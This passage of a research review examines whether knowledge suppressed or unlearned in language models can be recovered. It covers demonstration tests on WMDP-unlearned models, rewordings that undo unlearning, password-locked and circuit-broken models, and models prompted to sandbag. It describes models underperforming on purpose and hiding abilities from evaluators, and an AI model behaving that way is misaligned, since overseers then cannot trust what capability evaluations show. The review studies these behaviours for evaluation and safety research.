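Arora and colleagues also compared the law with three others: the power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. The table gives each law's typical error as a percentage of the average probability it was meant to match. The first two columns are for models before suppression, and the last two are for models after the two kinds of suppression described below.

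| Law | Fitted to whole curve | Predicted from first 5% | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.79% | 4.93% | 7.04% | 8.52% |
| Power | 2.74% | 6.21% | 6.95% | 8.47% |
| Bounded power | 2.72% | 11.38% | 6.87% | 8.39% |
| Logistic | 2.68% | 8.14% | 6.84% | 8.34% |

When the laws were fitted to the whole curve, the Bayesian law did worst each time, by a margin too small to matter. It was clearly the best at predicting the last 95% of the curve from the first 5%, but this advantage didn't last as the laws were fitted to more data. In the equal-steps runs, all four laws had average errors of about 3% once they were fitted to half the curve.

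The law's advantage also depended on a simplification. The full law for five generators needs 31 parameters, because each generator has its own probability for the output of every other one. Arora and colleagues cut this to 16 by setting some of those probabilities equal. Without the simplification, the extrapolation error was 18.20%, the highest of all. When they equated the probabilities in a different way, the error was 6.03%, only slightly lower than the power law's.

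The extrapolation scores come from models before suppression, whose curves rise from the start. A strongly suppressed task has a nearly flat curve at first, as in the second column of the worked example, so the first few points give little information about the rest. According to the paper's abstract, the law accurately predicts when suppressed behaviour will return. For the suppressed synthetic models, the errors above support only the weaker claim that the law can fit the return once the whole curve is available.

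### Suppressing four of the five

Arora and colleagues then trained the models to favour the first generator over the other four, and used demonstrations from all five to see what had changed.

Their first method was supervised fine-tuning, which continued ordinary next-token training on text from the first generator alone. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of that in five passes through the original data. This training leaves out the other four generators but does not penalize them.

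During fine-tuning, the estimated prior shifted abruptly to the favoured generator, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors a great deal but barely changed the models' knowledge of each generator. This is the kind of suppression shown in the first column of the worked example, and demonstrations can undo it.

With more fine-tuning, *P* for the neglected generators fell too. In the equal-compute runs, this happened after about the same amount of fine-tuning in models of every size. In the equal-steps runs, larger models had also seemed to retain their knowledge longer, but Arora and colleagues concluded that the effects of size were exaggerated because the small models were undertrained. The remaining effect is that a larger model's priors are harder to shift, but this was tested only in models with 22 to 114 million parameters,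 which are far smaller than today's chatbots.

Their second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, like those Łucki and colleagues used for their refusal-trained model. Here the preferred response was text from the first generator and the rejected one was text from one of the other four. If *y*₁ is the preferred response and *y*₂ the rejected one, training increases

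ln[*p*(*y*₁) / *p*₀(*y*₁)] − ln[*p*(*y*₂) / *p*₀(*y*₂)]

where *p* is the probability under the model in training and *p*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO.

DPO changed much more than the prior. In the equal-steps runs, a small amount of DPO suppressed the four disfavoured generators so thoroughly that demonstrations could not restore them. With more DPO, the model also got worse at the favoured generator, and eventually demonstrations stopped helping.

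This can happen because the objective rewards only the gap between the two responses. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%. If the preferred response falls to 1% and the rejected one to 0.001%, the preferred response has become ten times less likely, but the objective still improves because the gap has widened. Arora and colleagues note that other researchers had already seen this failure.

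None of the four laws could describe the collapsed curves. In the equal-steps runs, the laws' average errors after DPO were tens of thousands of times the average probability, or more. These figures are so large mostly because the measure divides the error by the average probability, which DPO had driven almost to zero. In the equal-compute runs, the errors stayed around 8%, although they also grew with more DPO.

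These results contradict any general rule that training after the main phase changes only the prior. But they don't establish that DPO removed the knowledge, because *P* is an estimate based on how the model responds to one kind of prompt. Finding out whether the weights still held the four generators would require a stronger test, such as retraining the model briefly to see how quickly it recovered them.

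### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction training

Arora and colleagues next tested seven publicly available chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used six datasets: true-or-false claims that need common sense (CREAK), logic questions with four options (LogiQA), three yes/no personality tests for traits such as narcissism, and prohibited requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window, then dropped the last tenth of each, where many models deteriorated.

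No law was clearly better than the others. Average errors were 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law, 16.4% for the bounded version and 16.0% for the logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The fits were very good on some personality tests, with errors under 2%, but poor on HarmBench. The Bayesian law's error on HarmBench was 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 121% for Gemma 2B, so the typical error was larger than the quantity being predicted, and the other laws did no better.

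Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The fitted priors for prohibited requests and for the three personality traits were lower in Instruct, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still approached its maximum in both models. They took this as further evidence that instruction training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

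Their own estimates don't support the word "merely". If the prior alone had changed, *P* and *K* would be about the same in both versions. Each personality test has two values of *P*, one for answers that match the trait and one for answers that don't, so the table gives a range.

| Dataset | *P*, Base | *P*, Instruct | *K*, Base | *K*, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
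| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| CREAK | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.399 | 0.222 |
| LogiQA | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.033 | 1.539 |

Both change on every dataset. On HarmBench, Instruct levels off at less than half the height of Base. On a simple reading of the law, this would mean that instruction training eroded the task. On the personality tests, the plateau instead rises from a little over one half in Base to almost 1 in Instruct. Given enough demonstrations of a trait, Instruct shows it more consistently than Base.

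The HarmBench plateau of 0.39 doesn't show whether Instruct lost any hazardous knowledge either. To avoid running a separate classifier on every response, Arora and colleagues measured only the probability that the model would begin its answer with one particular compliant phrase, and didn't grade the rest. An answer that began differently would score low however much hazardous information it contained. The demonstrations had also been generated to open with that phrase, so part of the rise could come from the model copying it.

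The results do support the more limited conclusion that instruction training lowered the prior for unwanted behaviour but did not stop demonstrations from bringing it back. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raised the intercept without changing the exponent. *K* on HarmBench was higher in Instruct than in Base, so each demonstration had more effect after safety training, but *K* was still very small. With *K* at 0.035, the suppressed task in the first column of the worked example would need about 140 demonstrations instead of five to reach even odds.

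### Changing the prior directly

If a model's response to demonstrations combines a prior with accumulated evidence, changing the prior by other means should move the curve sideways. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the prior with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. They found the pattern for a personality trait by subtracting the model's average activity on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set.

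Their version of the law uses the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds) = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, *b* is the log odds before any demonstrations or steering, *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* its effect per unit. The constant *γ* sets the weight of the evidence. The main difference from Arora and colleagues' law is the exponent 1 − *α*, which makes evidence build up more slowly than the number of demonstrations. The odds are even when

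*N* = [−(*am* + *b*) / *γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

On five sets of yes/no personality questions with up to 128 demonstrations, steering toward a trait shifted the curve left, so fewer demonstrations were needed, and steering away from it shifted the curve right. The law's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97.

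Steering gives better evidence for a separate prior than the comparison of Base and Instruct does, because it is a controlled change to a single model. But the steering results aren't evidence about erosion. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model certain of the trait always gives the matching answer, which fixes the plateau at 1, and they chose datasets on which the model nearly reached it. Their law has no equivalent of *P*, so it could not represent a model that had partly forgotten a task.

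The slower build-up of evidence makes deep suppression harder to detect. If *α* were 0.5 in the worked example, the number of demonstrations needed for even odds would be squared. With a prior of 0.001, it would take about 25 demonstrations instead of five, and with a prior of one in a million, about 99 instead of ten. A five-demonstration test would miss the suppressed task in both cases.

### Are language models Bayesian?

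A law derived from Bayes' theorem can fit a model that does not perform Bayesian inference, and the logistic curve, which has no such derivation, fitted about as well. Arora and colleagues say their results strengthen the case that language models perform Bayesian inference but do not necessarily prove it. They add that current models may not be capable of full Bayesian reasoning over everything on the web, even if they behave in an approximately Bayesian way.

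Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had concluded that it is not. A Bayesian learner can't gain information from its own guesses, and their test relies on this. Suppose a model sees 50 coin tosses and predicts the next one, either immediately or after inventing further tosses and adding them to the prompt. Over many repetitions, the two predictions should agree on average. In tests on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average predictions held steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires.

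Simpler coin-toss experiments have given the theory more support. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly followed the Bayesian updates and that their errors came mainly from poor priors. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and found errors in the updates themselves. They showed each model 100 tosses, one at a time, and asked it to predict the next. After 75 heads and 25 tails, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would put the chance of heads at 76/102, or about 75%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 100%.

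Errors like these would distort estimates of *ρ*, *P* and *K*. A model that updates too weakly needs more demonstrations than its prior alone would require, so the task looks more deeply suppressed than it is.

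## Five-example tests of models unlearned on biology and cybersecurity

Arora and colleagues knew what their small models had learned because they had generated the data themselves. For a model trained on the web, the practical way to check for forgotten knowledge is to test it with questions. For hazardous science, researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Several research groups have since given unlearned models five worked examples before WMDP questions and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the knowledge came back.

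### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Because a public exam on building weapons would be dangerous, the questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as an earlier step or a single component. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. The two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

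Li and colleagues report a total of 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the released set. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports 1,273 questions in the biology part.

An ideal unlearned model would score about 25% on WMDP, the chance level, and do as well as it did before unlearning on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Researchers still use the benchmark, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) cautions that a low score alone does not show selective forgetting.

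### How LLMU and RMU work

Both methods train on continuous text, not on the exam questions. For WMDP, the forget set consists of biology papers and passages about cybersecurity from the code-sharing site GitHub.

LLMU works on the model's output. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set and, to protect other knowledge, penalizes the model for predicting other text differently from the original model. In the version that Doshi and Stickland tested, training minimizes

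*ε*₁ × (log-likelihood of the forget text) + *ε*₃ × (divergence from the original model on other text)

The divergence is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities match, and the two constants set the balance between forgetting and preservation. The first term has no lower limit because a log-likelihood can fall indefinitely, so too much of this training can damage the whole model. LLMU normally has another term that trains the model toward random answers. Doshi and Stickland left it out because their text was not in question-and-answer form, and they acknowledge that including it might have improved the results.

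RMU works inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to produce a fixed random list there whenever it reads forget text. On other text, it trains the model to produce the same numbers as before. If *h*(*x*) is the activity at that layer for text *x*, *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activity and *u* is the random list, training minimizes

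‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² on forget text + *α* ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² on other text

Here *c* sets the size of the random target, and *α* sets the weight on preservation. The later layers then receive noise whenever the subject comes up. A model can meet this objective by learning to recognize the subject and overwrite its own activations, without losing any facts stored elsewhere in its weights.

Li and colleagues describe an earlier form of the method, called CUT, which pushes the model's internal activity in a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on WMDP cybersecurity, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The team also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity, which did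 only slightly better than chance. The team concluded that CUT does more than hide the information superficially.

### Five questions from other subjects

Doshi and Stickland applied LLMU and RMU to Zephyr-7B and the chat version of Llama 3 8B. In one set of experiments, they tried to remove knowledge of the WMDP material on biology and cybersecurity. In another, they tried to remove general biology knowledge, as covered by Wikipedia, and tested the models on ten MMLU subjects ranging from nutrition to virology.

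The five demonstrations in each prompt came from one of 17 other MMLU subjects, such as physics, marketing or international law. Doshi and Stickland also tried 25 ways of changing the question, such as translating it, turning it into a poem or putting filler text before it. Their main results give only the most successful of these 42 prompts for each model.

Five demonstrations worked best in five of the twelve comparisons, and translations worked best in another five. The 1,750% accuracy gain cited in the paper's introduction came from translating the questions into Farsi. The largest gain from demonstrations was 250%.

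Even that figure depends heavily on a low starting point. For all but one of the eight unlearned models, Doshi and Stickland adjusted the training until accuracy on the forgotten subject fell below 20% while general ability stayed acceptable. A model that had forgotten everything but still chose a letter each time would score about 25%, so it would not have qualified. The procedure therefore favours models that often give no valid answer, and these can improve a lot just by answering. The 1,750% gain took Llama from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance.

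### Answering more and knowing more

Overall accuracy is the product of two quantities:

overall accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on answered questions

Doshi and Stickland report both accuracies, so dividing one by the other gives the share of questions the model answered. The table does this for the five cases where demonstrations worked best. Each pair of figures shows the result without demonstrations, then with five. The last column estimates accuracy on the questions the model answered only with demonstrations, assuming its answers to the other questions stayed the same.

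| Model and forgotten subject | Overall accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered | Accuracy on newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU, general biology | 7% → 26% | 16% → 48% | 47% → 54% | 57% |
| Llama, LLMU, general biology | 12% → 40% | 20% → 62% | 57% → 64% | 68% |
| Llama, RMU, general biology | 14% → 38% | 40% → 89% | 34% → 42% | 49% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | 11% → 21% | 36% → 70% | 30% → 30% | 31% |
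| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 11% → 24% | 27% → 65% | 40% → 37% | 36% |

The shares for general biology are approximate, because those scores are averages over ten subjects.

Out of 100 general biology questions, Zephyr with LLMU would answer 16 and get 7 right. With five physics questions as demonstrations, it would answer 48 and get 26 right. Its overall accuracy is 3.5 times as high, mostly because it answers three times as many questions. The new answers are not guesses, because guessing would get about a quarter of them right and lower accuracy on answered questions from 47% to about 32%, but it rose to 54%. The original Zephyr scored 65% on this test, so the unlearned model had kept much of its biology knowledge, and five physics questions can't have taught it any. The model already showed this knowledge without demonstrations, since 47% is well above chance, and the demonstrations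 mainly got it to use the knowledge more often.

Llama with RMU shows almost nothing of the kind on WMDP biology. Its overall accuracy nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.3%, but so did the share of questions it answered. Accuracy on answered questions rose only from 29.6% to 30.4%. For every 70 questions answered, guessing would give 17 or 18 right answers, and the model got about 21. With nearly 900 answers, that gap is probably too large to be luck. But it is small for a model that scored 71% before unlearning, and it comes from the best of 42 prompts. Taken alone, these results would suggest that RMU had removed nearly all of the knowledge and that the demonstrations had only made the model more likely to pick a letter.

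The other two RMU results are less clear. On general biology, Llama got about half of its newly answered questions right. On cybersecurity, Zephyr scored 37%, but the original model scored only 44% on the questions it answered.

Accuracy on answered questions can mislead because it leaves out the questions the model didn't answer. If the model mostly answers the easier questions, or those that least resemble the forgotten material, its accuracy on them will overstate what it knows about the rest. This makes it hard to estimate how much an LLMU model has kept. It is less of a problem for the claim that the model has kept something, because a model that had lost the subject should do little better than chance even on easy questions, except those it could answer from general knowledge or clues in the wording.

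### Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages

Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned every unlearned model on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. After 1,000 training steps, eleven of the twelve scores were within two percentage points of the original model's. The exception was Zephyr with RMU on general biology, which reached 60% compared with 65% originally. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for a full recovery.

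Llama with RMU reached 72.0% on WMDP biology, slightly above its original 71.0%. The model had scored 21.3% with five demonstrations, so the demonstrations had revealed almost none of the knowledge it still had.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the web pages probably did not teach the models the answers. The questions cover specialist topics such as viral vectors, and a small sample of general web text is unlikely to contain many of the answers, let alone enough to restore the scores almost exactly. A control model that had never learned the subject would have settled whether they did, but the study did not include one.

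### The formatting objection

Jang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about RMU. They tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP biology, using much the same rewordings as Doshi and Stickland, and argue that formatting explains many of the reported recoveries better than retrieved knowledge does. A model that used to write gibberish will score higher if a new prompt gets it to answer with a letter, even if every letter is a guess.

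The evidence comes from comparing the model's written answers with the letter it gave the highest probability. Zephyr with RMU wrote a valid letter on only 37% of the plain questions, and 39% of those answers were right. On the other 63% of questions, its most probable letter was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The model was therefore not favouring the right letter on these questions and then writing something else.

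Across the rewordings, Zephyr's written answers were correct for 9% to 19% of all questions. When Jang and colleagues scored the most probable letter instead, accuracy varied less, from 27% to 33%. Most of the variation in written scores came from how often the model produced a letter.

In some of their figures, unreadable answers instead score 25%, as if the model had guessed. If Doshi and Stickland's results are adjusted the same way, demonstrations raise the score of Llama with RMU on WMDP biology only from 27% to 29%, so the near-doubling disappears. But they still raise the score of Llama with LLMU on general biology from 32% to 49%. Formatting therefore accounts for the first recovery but not the second. LLMU was not among the eight methods that Jang and colleagues tested.

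They also tested Zephyr after unlearning with another method, ELM. The model gave valid letters about 90% of the time but was only about 30% accurate. Putting meaningless Hindi filler text before the questions raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Formatting can't explain this recovery, since most answers were already valid letters. With the filler, linear probes also began to detect the right answers in the model's activations. The filler contains no biology, so this is strong evidence that the model was recalling knowledge it still had.

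No rewording had a comparable effect on the other methods. RMU, PB&J and RR resisted every rewording while keeping most of the model's general ability. The remaining four also resisted, but they had lowered general ability, which may partly explain why. Five demonstrations from WMDP biology itself, none overlapping with the test questions, failed on both RMU and ELM.

Jang and colleagues take the results for RMU as a sign that it removes knowledge robustly. Doshi and Stickland's fine-tuning results are strong evidence against this. A linear probe reads the activations that a prompt produces, not the weights. If a model trained with RMU overwrites its activations as soon as it detects the subject, the later layers never compute the answer, so a probe can't find it. The facts may still be in the weights, and the model could use them again once a little training has disabled the overwriting.

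### When the most probable letter is misleading

Scoring the most probable letter avoids the problem of unreadable answers, but it can still miss knowledge. Pan and Wang (2026) used this scoring throughout *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They tested RMU, gradient ascent (reversed training, as in LLMU) and NPO, a more stable method related to gradient ascent. Their models were again Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B.

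Each model received five demonstrations on either hazardous biology or sociology, in either multiple-choice or open-ended format. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology for the two original models and some of the unlearned ones. "KL" and "GD" are two ways of protecting the model's other knowledge during unlearning.

| Model | No examples | Biology, multiple-choice | Biology, open-ended | Sociology, multiple-choice |
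|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama, NPO + KL | 25.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.4% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Zephyr, NPO + GD | 24.9% | 37.9% | 24.9% | 29.0% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 26.2% | 26.0% | 31.3% |

For the NPO models, the format of the examples mattered more than the subject. Five multiple-choice sociology questions helped more than five open-ended questions about the forgotten biology. Sociology questions can't teach virology, and they raised the original Llama's score by less than two points, so the eight-point rise in the NPO version looks like recall. But unlearning had also cut this model's MMLU score to 28%, about half the original's, and the sociology questions raised that to 37%, so they seem to have partly repaired a general difficulty with multiple-choice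 questions.

In a second experiment, Pan and Wang told each model when its answer was wrong, ruled out the letter it had chosen, and scored its choice among the remaining three, where chance is 33%. The twelve models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO picked the right letter 51% to 68% of the time on biology. With five demonstrations, none of them had scored above 38% on biology questions with all four options, where chance is 25%.

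The likely explanation is that unlearning made these models favour one answer letter regardless of the question. On the cybersecurity questions, five of the six Zephyr models treated with gradient ascent or NPO scored exactly 26.57%, which would be unlikely unless they all gave the same letter. When the test excluded that letter, the models' ranking of the other three revealed their knowledge. A model can therefore score at chance when judged by its most probable letter and still retain a good deal of knowledge, only part of which five demonstrations bring out.

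The two models unlearned with RMU again behaved differently. After a wrong answer, they picked the right letter only 35% and 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

### A null result on Yi-6B

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of a five-example test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests, using scientific abstracts and computer code as the forget set. Accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero.

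They then tried to restore the model's accuracy. Five demonstrations from the forget set raised it to 0.01%, and paraphrased prompts and a standard jailbreak raised it to 0.03%. Storing the weights at lower precision had no effect, although it has undone unlearning in other studies. Retraining the model on the forget set brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

Retraining a model on the material it is supposed to have forgotten could teach it that material again. Xu and colleagues therefore also retrained the model on the same amount of unrelated data, and accuracy still rose to 65.7%. Much of the ability must have survived in some form, even though prompting with demonstrations did not reveal it.

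General damage to the model explains most of this failure. With the same method and a slightly lower learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Its score on a common-sense test dropped from 73.1% to 19.6%, and it could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems it was given. A model this damaged can't use five examples of anything. The null result is therefore very weak evidence about selectively unlearned models, which still work normally on other subjects.

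### Does unlearning work like a refusal filter?

Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning methods teach the model a filter that makes it refuse harmful questions, but do not remove the information. Their fine-tuning results support the claim that the information survives, though "refuse" describes the effect of some methods better than others.

The high accuracy on answered questions suggests that LLMU leaves knowledge intact behind some kind of barrier, but the barrier is not selective enough to call a filter. LLMU training on general biology raised Zephyr's perplexity on web pages from 7.9 to about 2 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Many of the missing answers are probably due to the model having trouble writing anything, rather than refusing.

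RMU is more selective. It raised the same model's perplexity only to 10.3, and it seems to respond to the subject of the prompt. When Pan and Wang put five hazardous biology questions before ordinary MMLU questions, the RMU version of Llama fell from 55% to 23%, while five sociology questions raised it to 61%. Demonstrations close to the forgotten subject can evidently trigger the mechanism that the tester is trying to get past. This may be why five WMDP examples did not help the RMU model in Jang and colleagues' test, and it is a good reason to take demonstrations from another subject.

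RMU also differs from refusal tuning. A model trained to refuse can usually still work out the answer, so a prompt that overcomes the refusal often gets a correct one. RMU seems to interfere with recall itself. When its mechanism is active, neither the letter probabilities nor the probes show any sign of the answer. Encouraging an RMU model to respond makes it give an answer letter more often, but with accuracy little better than guessing, as happened with Llama on WMDP biology.

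Stronger unlearning may do more lasting damage. Xu and colleagues ran RMU at several learning rates and then retrained each model on the forget set. Accuracy on the forgotten material returned to 79.8% at the lowest rate but only to 45.5% at the highest, which had also nearly wiped out the model's performance on everything else. If RMU had only added a filter that retraining could switch off, there would not be such a gap, though longer retraining might have narrowed it.

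## Password-locked models and the comparison with fine-tuning

When five demonstrations fail to raise an unlearned model's score, either the model has lost the knowledge or the test has missed it. Fine-tuning can sometimes show which is true, but it may also teach the model the answers. Some researchers avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. They know the ability is there and how well the model performs with it, so they can count each failed test as a false negative.

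### How a password lock works

The usual design comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a particular phrase and badly if it doesn't. To make one, they collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then trained a third model, with the same starting weights as the strong one, on both sets:

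- password + problem + password → strong model's answer
- problem without the password → weak model's answer

The password was a bland sentence. A wrong password appeared in 80% of the weak examples, so the model had to learn the exact phrase rather than react to any unusual text.

The score with the password is the ceiling, and the score without it is the floor. A tester who doesn't know the password tries to get from one to the other:

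share recovered = (test score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% locked and 70% unlocked, a prompt that gets it to 45% has recovered half of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. The prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

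### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

The researchers locked five abilities: writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs in programs, answering MMLU questions, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. In the code experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write programs as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, without the password. On the realistic tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest this is probably because a whole program or worked solution gives the model more information than the single letter that answers an MMLU question, and is harder to memorize.

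The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed well below their ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations they received.

Recovery extended well beyond the subject of the demonstrations. Training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics completely unlocked the others. When a model had both code and mathematics locked, demonstrations of either helped recover the other. On MMLU, examples from one group of subjects usually restored performance on the rest, though some groups worked better than others. This remained largely true even when each subject had its own password.

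The only result Greenblatt and colleagues report for few-shot prompting is that it was sometimes not enough to restore performance on MMLU, where fine-tuning usually closed the gap. But they had designed that lock to withstand few-shot prompting. They paired every MMLU question in the training data with one correctly answered example, so the model had practised answering badly after a correct demonstration. The result shows that a lock can resist demonstrations, but not how often suppression would do so without such practice.

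### Circuit breaking

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning more directly in *The Elicitation Game*. They used ordinary password-locked models and a harder kind made by adding circuit breaking, extra training that changes both the model's internal activity and its output when the password is missing. Circuit breaking, technically called representation rerouting (RR), was one of the three methods that resisted every rewording in Jang and colleagues' tests of unlearning.

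*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarizes Hofstätter and colleagues' finding that both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Prompting may have done worse on code because a program needs hundreds of good tokens in a row, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one. Long answers seem to help fine-tuning, as the single-demonstration results suggest.

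Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) included several of the same models in a later comparison, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table gives accuracy for versions of Mistral. "Opening words" means the tester wrote the start of the model's reply, committing it to a correct answer.

| Model | Five demonstrations | Opening words | Fine-tuning |
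|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 58% | 57% | 28% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51% | 50% | 18% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 27% | 61% | 58% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28% | 25% | 29% |

Five demonstrations unlocked both ordinary password-locked models but neither circuit-broken model. According to Le and colleagues, the data for these models came from WMDP, which uses four-choice questions, so the circuit-broken models' scores of 27% and 28% are probably no better than guessing. A tester who relied on demonstrations would have concluded that the circuit-broken base model had almost no knowledge of the material, although a few opening words raised its score to 61%.

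Fine-tuning did worse than prompting with demonstrations on the ordinary locks, contrary to what one would expect from the earlier work. Its scores on the base model also varied by about 17 points between runs. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations, and results on MMLU had already shown that removing multiple-choice locks can take hundreds. By contrast, Le and colleagues fine-tuned eleven password-locked models from three families and recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden accuracy.

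Circuit breaking can make fine-tuning fail too. Le and colleagues trained a circuit-broken model on which neither fine-tuning nor any of their fixed edits to the model's activity recovered more than 19%. The password brought accuracy to within four points of the original model's, so the ability was still there.

The scoring method can hide such a failure. An edit to the internal activity of one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models appeared to recover 89% when Le and colleagues scored only the probabilities of the answer letters. But much of the text was incoherent when they let the model write freely, and the real recovery was 35%.

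### Models told to underperform

A prompt can also create a hidden ability. Niyigaba and colleagues gave four unmodified models an incentive to answer questions wrongly, which makes the models sandbag, or underperform on purpose. They then added five correct demonstrations. All the demonstrations came from MMLU, so on WMDP they were from a different exam. These are the WMDP results:

| Model | Told to underperform | With five demonstrations | After fine-tuning |
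|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 25% | 20% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49% | 48% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 22% | 58% |

Demonstrations worked very well on Qwen, where they beat fine-tuning on all three exams in the study. But they lowered Mistral's accuracy. On ARC, a school science exam, it fell from 17% to 6% with demonstrations, while fine-tuning raised it to 86%. Llama barely improved with demonstrations. GPT-OSS had little suppressed knowledge to recover, and demonstrations recovered less than half of what fine-tuning did.

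A score of 6% is so far below chance that the model must usually recognize the right answer in order to avoid it, provided that it is giving valid answers at all. The demonstrations may even have helped Mistral identify the right answers and avoid them. The test failed by the usual rule, since accuracy didn't rise, but a score this far below chance is a strong reason to suspect hidden knowledge. A model that imitates a weaker one doesn't produce this kind of evidence.

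### One demonstration and a weak control

A gain from demonstrations can also be misleading. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding the security flaw in a short C or C++ program. The locked models reported easy flaws and concealed hard ones.

With a plain prompt, the password-locked model reported 0.7% of the hard flaws, and one solved example raised this to 13.7%. The original model went from 71% to 81%, and a smaller model that could rarely find such flaws went from 8% to 28%. The smaller model had no hidden ability to recover, so the example must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what sort of flaw to look for. The locked model gained less than this control, so its improvement is poor evidence of a hidden ability, even though it had one.

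Fine-tuning revealed more than prompting did. After 64 steps of training on ordinary chat, the locked model reported 31% of the hard flaws. The same training lowered the original model to 32%, so it apparently removed the lock but damaged the skill in both models. Two steps of training on the smaller model's attempts at hard problems brought the locked model to 61%.

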